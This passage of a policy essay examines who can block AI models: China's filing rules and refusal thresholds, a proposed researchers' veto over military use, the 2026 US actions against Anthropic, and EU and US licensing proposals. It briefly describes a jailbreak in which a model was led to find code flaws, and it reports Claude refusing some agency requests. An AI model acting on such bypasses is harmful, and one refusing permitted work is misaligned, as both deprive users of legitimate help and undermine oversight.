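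Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the authorities. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have required providers to apply for an assessment before offering any generative AI service to the public.

The authorities act against services that skip filing. They can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation and use technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law firm's review of the year, describes a 2025 national campaign that targeted unfiled models, among other abuses. By June 2025, websites and AI platforms guided by Shanghai's regulator had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline for breaking the rules.

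A national standard has been in force since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists several thresholds that developers must meet. In a sample of the model's output, taken before any further processing, at least 90 per cent must be free of 31 types of risk. Developers may not train on a data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions adds that the output test uses 1,000 questions, and that a model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of 300 questions that it should not answer.

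The standard also limits refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, but it must answer all others. Developers must also bring their models' answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The standard therefore affects what a model says on permitted subjects as well as which subjects it avoids.

The number of approved services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025. The latest official count, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications use a model that has already passed and need only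 register with a local office. These figures do not equal the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026). The official announcement also omits refusals and any services that developers abandoned in advance.

This growth is some evidence against the fear that approval rules mainly protect incumbents. Foreign companies have passed too. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reports that Apple and Samsung were among seven companies whose on-phone AI services completed filing in July 2026. Established companies still have advantages, since Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped to draft the standard that both their own services and those of newcomers have to meet. They know the technology, so their participation does not prove that they bent the rules in their favour. A newcomer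 can avoid much of the work by building on a model that has already passed, but it then depends on that model's owner.

The effect on speech is clearer. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems in China are designed and operated. Because approval is conditional on meeting such requirements, every company that wants customers will build a censored chatbot at its own expense, without the government having to commission one.

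The Chinese state has many other powers over companies, so nobody can say how much of this self-censorship comes from the gate alone. The gate also does not cover some of the risks a safety regulator would worry about most. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop and use AI without offering it to the public, so these rules would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

### A researchers' veto over military use

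A veto can also protect people against an abusive government if someone outside the government holds it. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd use an informal veto at the last moment. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving researchers a formal veto before their work reaches an army.

Under their proposal, a committee could halt the transfer or deployment of research if it found a credible risk of military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups or violations of international law. Researchers who objected would be protected from retaliation, and there would be a way to appeal. Universities could write the veto into their licences, and funding agencies could make it a condition of grants. One example committee has at least two academics, one expert in ethics or policy, and two representatives of communities the research might affect.

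Sahoo and colleagues support the idea with a small mathematical model, which assumes that responsibility weakens as more people share it. In a chain of *n* people, the enforceable share of responsibility is 0.95^(*n*−1)/*n*, or about 13 per cent for six people. Competition also weakens restraint. With the model's default values, institutions that choose their own level of restraint settle at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if they document every ethical risk, they prevent only 0.13 × 0.15, or about 2 per cent, of the harm.

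With a veto, the model sets enforceability to 100 per cent and restraint to whatever level the committee enforces. A committee that enforced a restraint of 0.8 would therefore prevent 80 per cent of the harm, but this result depends on the assumption that the veto works. A captured committee that enforced no restraint would prevent none of the harm, which is worse than the 2 per cent prevented without any veto.

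The precedents are stronger evidence, though they are uneven. In the United States, review boards must approve federally funded medical research on people before it begins. This power is a real veto, but it does not cover what others later do with the findings. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but it cannot impose sanctions. It refers cases to the UN Security Council, where, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, powerful states can use their vetoes to shield themselves and their allies.

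Sahoo and colleagues also admit that "hostile actors" could capture the researchers' veto. A foreign intelligence service that influenced a few committee members could block defensive research in a rival country while its own laboratories carried on. A defence contractor could try to get the committee to refuse a competitor's licence and approve its own. University managers who appointed the members could use them to punish an unpopular colleague. If public grants depended on accepting the veto, officials at the funding agency could decide which universities had broken the rules and should lose their grants.

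Two details of the proposal would make such abuse easier. Sahoo and colleagues say the veto should apply to transfer and deployment rather than publication, but their sample grant condition also requires the committee to review research on autonomous systems before publication. A captured committee could delay publication of an audit that had found a hidden loyalty in a military drone. Sahoo and colleagues also want affected communities to direct institutional resources towards technologies for peace and justice. That is directive power, however good the cause, and whoever captured the committee would gain it.

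The damage would be limited, because the committee could refuse only its own institution's work. A country whose defence research it blocked might get similar research elsewhere. An army with bad intentions could do the same, particularly since most frontier models are built by companies, not universities, and companies do not depend on research grants. A faction would therefore gain little by capturing such a narrow veto, but the veto would also do little to stop a determined government.

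### Which premises survive

The third premise is almost entirely right. People with the authority to decide what AI systems are for can use it to produce systems that serve themselves, although engineers, courts and leaks can get in the way. Engineers would be less of an obstacle if AI systems took over their work.

The second premise is true of any single refusal. It fails when an agency can repeatedly choose whom to refuse and at least one developer is willing to please it. It is also no reassurance when the conspirators already run the developer and only need the agency to approve what they have built.

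The first premise fits a group trying to seize power better than it fits one that already has it. A government that wants to stay in office may only need to deny useful systems to its opponents.

Requiring a veto holder to treat all developers alike would prevent much of this abuse, because the holder could no longer win a company's loyalty by making it a monopoly. But China's standard applies the same 31 risks to every developer, and the government still controls what their products may say. A test of selectivity should therefore also cover the grounds for refusal, which may let the holder favor friends over critics based on what a model says. An official could do this easily under a ban on content that harms the nation's image, but hardly at all under a limit on help with biological weapons.

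## The US government and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government singled out one AI developer, Anthropic, for exclusion. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. In March the Pentagon barred Anthropic from its supply chain, and in June the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*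 (2026). The two limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop a prohibited use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions on how Claude could be used. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (formerly Secretary of Defense), ordered that every contract for AI services include a similar term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

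The Pentagon held that the government should decide how to use its tools within the law. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The practical worry was that an officer who needed permission in the middle of an operation, like a licence applicant, could not act until Anthropic gave it.

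On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

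Hegseth's word "veto" was partly accurate. Anthropic claimed a right to refuse two uses of its model that others might propose, and it had no power to start an operation or choose its target. The veto was weak, however, because the company could not detect a breach and the Pentagon could buy a different model.

### The designation

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation he made on 3 March was narrower, excluding Anthropic's products only from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

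He used two laws. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

The contract was worth at most $200 million to Anthropic over two years. The company expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone if defence contractors and federal agencies all stopped dealing with it. The government therefore had far more leverage from its power to stop others from dealing with Anthropic than from its own spending.

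Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press and could no longer be trusted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The government still feared that the company would secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a future version.

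Two incidents supported this fear, though neither is strong evidence. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

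Thayer (2026), writing from outside the Pentagon, defends its position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier creates too much uncertainty if missions depend on it and it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not justify requiring a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's announcement did.

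The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military needed Claude.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Lin heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation and to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements of 27 February. She suspended all three in March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that good-faith limits in a contract did not make the company a saboteur under section 3252. According to The Jerusalem Post, the government maintained that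 it had acted because of the refused contract terms, not Anthropic's opinions. Lin answered that the government had not shown it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

She relied partly on *Vullo*, the case about pressure on the gun lobby's insurers. Her ruling suggests that a developer refusing an official's demand can claim free speech protection by arguing its case in public. A company that refused in silence would have found it much harder to win on this ground.

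The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 act. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk) against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated the product by training Claude to refuse some tasks, and that its motive did not matter under the 2018 act. The judges in the majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions." They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section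 3252, but they rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act also required malicious intent.

The majority's reading gives officials a lot of discretion. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could describe almost any developer as manipulating its product. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security, but courts defer to that kind of judgment.

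In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected that it would.

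A win would probably not bring back Anthropic's military business. The Pentagon had planned to phase out Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*, and even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from other companies.

### The export directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it could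 not check everyone's nationality that quickly. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic: the section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department require a licence by informing the exporter. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. If it does not, the legal basis for much of the order is doubtful.

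The government cited an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic said the letter gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, in which the user asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known weaknesses, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a bypass.

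Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government, so outsiders had to rely largely on the company's description of the flaw. Lutnick's fear could be reasonable even if that description is right. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a way past most of a model's safeguards at once, and a foreign intelligence service might be the first. But the same could happen to any company's model. Anthropic objected that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It also repeated that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

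Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### What ended the suspension

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter of 26 June, he found the safeguards appropriate and wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he removed the licence requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, ending an 18-day suspension.

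Anthropic promised designated government partners wider early access to future models that materially advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company also announced more joint research, information sharing and testing before release. It started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for grading jailbreaks, based partly on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks and how easy it is to find.

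A severity scale directly addresses the type of flaw that apparently caused the suspension. Early access does so only if the government uses it to look for such flaws. If the government's partners also use the models for their own work before anyone else can, they gain an advantage unrelated to jailbreaks.

### Vetoes, orders and a possible bargain

The three tests from the first section separate the government's acts as follows.

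| Act | Who started it | If the government had done nothing | Could Anthropic comply by doing nothing? | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for "all lawful uses" | Pentagon | The two limits stay | No | A buyer's offer; with threats behind it, an attempt to direct purposes |
| Threat to compel supply | Pentagon | Anthropic may withhold Claude | No | Directive, threatened only |
| Instruction to keep serving the military during the phase-out | President and Pentagon | Anthropic may leave sooner | No | Directive |
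| Refusal to buy | President and agencies | Purchases continue | Yes | Neither; a customer's choice |
| Ban on contractors' use of Claude | Pentagon | Contractors choose for themselves | Yes | Selective veto |
| Export directive | Commerce Department | Both models stay available | Almost; it had to switch off access | Late, selective veto |
| Early access to future models | Unclear | No new early access | No | Conditional approval, if it was the price of lifting the directive |

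In the posts that expelled Anthropic, the government also instructed it to keep serving the military. Hegseth wrote that the company would continue its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. Anthropic had already offered to help with the change of supplier, so the government never had to test whether it could enforce the instruction.

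The Pentagon tried to use a veto, the contractor ban, as an order. Hegseth named the demand and the penalty at the same meeting, so the link between them was explicit. The attempt failed because Anthropic preferred the penalty to giving up its limits. However, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. An authority that wants a system built or supplied can fail to get it from one developer and still get much of what it wanted from another.

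Only the sequence of events is documented for the June directive. Lutnick blocked the models, Anthropic made commitments, and he lifted the block, mentioning one of the commitments in his letter. This looks like conditional approval, but the same sequence would occur if officials had a real worry, met Anthropic's engineers and became satisfied with the safeguards. In that case, Anthropic might have offered early access to avoid another surprise.

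### What critics infer about motive

Louise Marie Hurel drew a stronger conclusion while the directive was still in force. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), she argues that the government was "singling out" Anthropic to show what it could do to any AI company. She calls the wider trend securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may settle it outside ordinary politics. Hurel accepts that advanced AI deserves some attention from security officials. She objects that they decide who may use it by criteria outsiders cannot see, whereas the EU's AI Office at least requests access under a published law.

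Hurel worries most about capture. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with the government alone. A company that the Pentagon has just blacklisted has little leverage to refuse a request for "voluntary" access, such as the preview of new models that an executive order had introduced ten days before the directive. Anthropic's later promise of early access is consistent with her concern. But Hurel also notes that companies may want to give the government early access because it can help them win contracts, and the promise alone does not show which reason mattered more.

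Her argument that cutting off foreigners would weaken American control is easier to check over time. Allied governments and companies lost two advanced models overnight, so they have a reason to build their own or to adopt Chinese models with published weights. If enough of them do, an American export veto will matter less, as Carpenter expected of the FDA's veto once companies could profit elsewhere.

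The evidence about the government's motive for the June directive is mixed. The directive applied to a company that was suing the government, and Anthropic says rival models could find the same flaws. But it came from a different department, and officials had been working with Anthropic since April on using an earlier Mythos model for cyber defence. Lin found, based on emails and public posts, that the government's acts in February and March were retaliatory, but she did not rule on the export directive.

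The case establishes that officials can quickly use blocking power against a single firm during a dispute with it, under laws that Congress wrote for other dangers. It offers little evidence about a licensing law with fixed criteria, because neither the 2018 act nor the export letter set a test that Anthropic could pass to stay on the market.

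## Which powers current laws and proposals grant

The officials who acted against Anthropic used laws about supply chains and exports. No American statute expressly lets an official stop the release of an AI model because the model itself is too dangerous. The European Union has had such a power since August 2026, and several bills in Congress would create one. OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals that differ on whether the government should be able to block a release.

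### The main instruments

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and request changes or a withdrawal (Article 93). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers who refuse.

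American states have concentrated on disclosure. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped to pass. At federal level, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show their models to the government before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders first.

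Four bills would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026, then introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December.

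The table treats the proposals as if they were law.

| Instrument | Who can say no, and when | Grounds | If the authority is silent | What else it can order | Government use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, after release | "Necessary and appropriate" | Model stays on sale | Information, access, mitigation | No; access is for inspection |
| State laws (SB 53, RAISE, SB 315) | Nobody | None | Model goes on sale | Disclosure and incident reports | No |
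| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | None | Model goes on sale | Nothing | Early access; limits on use left open |
| White House Accord | Nobody | None | Model goes on sale | Nothing enforceable | None apparent |
| Defense Production Act | President can put other customers second | National defence | Developer chooses its customers | Supply, allocation, information | Yes |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody, though release waits for an evaluation | None | Model goes on sale after a deadline | Evaluation and disclosure | Access is for evaluation |
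| Anthropic's framework | Agency, possibly through a court, after a violation | Faulty evaluation, or significant risk in four areas | Model goes on sale | Testing, reports, security | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, before release | Failure to take part in testing | Unclear | Code, data and weights | Access is for testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, at any stage | Imminent catastrophic risk | Work continues | Audits and reports | None apparent |
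| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after an incident | Serious incident | System keeps running | A working means of shutdown | None apparent |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New department, before training | Size of the model during a pause; superintelligence afterwards | Training stays illegal | Safety rules | None apparent |

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

A developer can sell a model in the EU without the Commission's permission. Once the model is on the market, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." A restriction might keep the model available to some customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers copies customers already have.

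The article attaches its strictest condition to mitigation, a weaker measure than restriction, withdrawal or recall. A request for mitigation must follow a "serious and substantiated concern", while the other three measures only have to be necessary and appropriate. EU law still obliges the Commission to act proportionately, and a provider can go to court, but the text sets few specific limits on an official who wants a model off the market.

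The word "request" also sounds milder than it is, because a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A company that expected to earn more than this from European sales might be tempted to pay the fine and carry on, although it would be openly breaking the law.

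Before making a request, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This is a form of conditional approval, but the commitments have to address a systemic risk, so a promise of local investment would not qualify.

The European design's weakness is its timing. The Commission may need to request documents, wait for them, arrange an evaluation and hear the provider's side while the model is on sale. American drug companies often finished required studies late once they were selling the drug, and AI companies would have a similar reason to be slow.

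### The American preview and the White House pledge

Executive Order 14409 lets the government see the most capable models early but gives it no power to stop them. Under the order, officials must develop a classified benchmark for cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

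According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days for this preview, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Classifying the threshold makes sense if attackers could learn from a published benchmark which abilities matter. But developers then cannot check the NSA's decision against a published standard, and the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". This lack of transparency would be a serious defect in a veto, though it does less harm in a voluntary scheme because developers who disagree can decline to take part.

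Companies that decline may face consequences, though. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the export directive against Anthropic showed that the government had other ways to stop a model. A company's managers could reasonably prefer giving the government a month's preview to risking an unexpected letter from the Commerce Department.

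The order also leaves open what the government may do with a model during the preview. It calls for protections covering confidentiality, intellectual property and use, but does not limit use to testing. Developers and officials can together select the partners who get access next, which gives the government some influence over who benefits from a model first. The order separately directs officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models. These recipients are sensible, but the arrangement goes beyond checking a hazard and touches on who may use a system, which is a question of purpose.

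HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift in which the US government wants "unfettered access to and control over AI for its own use", while limiting foreigners' access to the best models. That is a fair description of the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic, but it is too strong for the June order alone, since a developer can refuse the preview without breaking any law.

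The White House Accord is weaker still, as it appears to have no legal force. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and reports that the pledge covers outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what the companies' models can do. Trump has presented the accord as the industry regulating itself.

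Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead it. The other members include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the force will coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, but it is not a conventional regulator. Trump's announcement did not say that it would have authority over training runs or releases. The force could still matter if officials who have powers over areas such as procurement or consumer protection use it to agree on how to exercise them.

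### OpenAI's evaluator and Anthropic's power to block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

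Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that under these terms "mandatory" is closer to "advisory". The requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Suppose five companies each release three covered models a year and CAISI has the staff to evaluate ten. Five of the fifteen would reach the public without a finished evaluation, and the backlog could get worse if companies released their models in the same month. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. The agency would still face a deadline, but a backlog would not automatically allow developers to release their models.

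Even a finished evaluation might not stop a determined developer. Disclosure could embarrass the company, and OpenAI wants to keep liability for severe harms. Khan replies that a lawsuit does not undo a catastrophe. Publicity and liability may be enough for ordinary defects, but they are a poor substitute for a veto when the damage would exceed what the company could pay.

Khan also identifies several ways the blueprint suits its author. It defines safety narrowly, leaving out fraud, privacy and discrimination, which create continuing costs for a company with a consumer product. It would have CAISI develop its methods with the firms it measures. It would also replace state laws on the same risks with a federal framework whose tests do not yet exist, so a badly timed law could remove the state rules before the federal ones worked. OpenAI later argued similarly, in *Advancing AI safety through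 state and federal action*, that the federal government should lead the testing.

There is also a respectable case for the design. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers is a legitimate aim. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought OpenAI's proposal far exceeded expectations. But OpenAI argues in it that no single company should decide the pace of AI progress, while leaving each company to decide whether to release its own model. An evaluation that cannot block a release does little to resolve that conflict.

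Anthropic published its alternative on 10 June, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. In an accompanying essay, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse.

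The detailed framework by Anthropic (2026) is more cautious than the comparison with aircraft. It offers legislators a range of ways to "block or deter" dangerous models and invites them to begin with a lighter version. In the main option, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed and published its required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
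- the evaluator lacked time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe in a covered area, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek restrictions on models already in use.

Anthropic adds optional safeguards against misuse of this power. The agency might have to ask a court to impose the remedy, except for temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge its decisions through a fast court procedure.

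This veto is weaker than Amodei's comparison suggests, for two reasons. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, but Anthropic's framework does not require approval before each release. And if legislators adopted all the safeguards, the agency could block a model for excessive risk only if the developer or an evaluator had already found the risk and a court then agreed. As veto-player theory predicts, each additional party that must agree to a block makes a release harder to reverse. This protects developers from vindictive officials, but it also makes a dangerous model harder to block if its developer has found a lenient evaluator. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

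Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Anthropic's proposal would revive accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance, or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. The proposal's scope partly answers the first accusation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the rules to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial limits would be exempt, however large its model. But a small company with a stolen or cheaply trained model could be just as dangerous as a large one.

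A company near the limits would have more reason to complain than Anthropic, because it would have to start publishing risk reports and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. Anthropic already publishes both. The rule on equal treatment also obviously appealed to Anthropic, which was then suing the Pentagon.

These interests don't settle whether either proposal is good. It is more useful to compare what each would let the government do to the company that wrote it. Anthropic's framework would let an agency get a court order keeping Anthropic's next model off the market, while OpenAI's blueprint would give no agency that power over OpenAI. The charge of self-interest over blocking power is therefore stronger against OpenAI.

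### What Congress has considered

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Unlike a typical licensing law, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests. The ban on deployment therefore mainly enforces the duty to provide information.

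Unlike the others, the bill would also have the department develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The department would only study these options, but nationalisation would give the government authority over what developers build as well as whether they may release it.

In the U.S. House of Representatives' draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), licensed private verification organisations would assess whether a developer's methods for managing catastrophic risk were adequate. Anthropic published its framework a week later and described a government power to block models as going beyond every existing proposal in Congress.

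The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would place duties on AI developers that increase with their size. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) emphasises the bill's audits, incident reports and national standard. Section 8 contains a more forceful power, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could also issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination.

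This power would apply earlier in a model's development than those in most other proposals. An official could interrupt a training run, or stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which California's definition of deployment would not allow. The grounds for using it are correspondingly narrow. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending. "Impending" is still open to argument, and the power would belong to the same office that sent Anthropic the June letter. But a written finding would at least have given Anthropic something specific to dispute.

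The forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out a gap between what officials would learn and what they could do. A developer would have to report a loss of control over a model even if it had harmed nobody, but the secretary could intervene only in very serious cases. The gap is partly justified, because a mistaken shutdown would do more harm than an unnecessary report and should require more evidence. It becomes a problem if a series of small incidents reveals a growing danger that never looks imminent.

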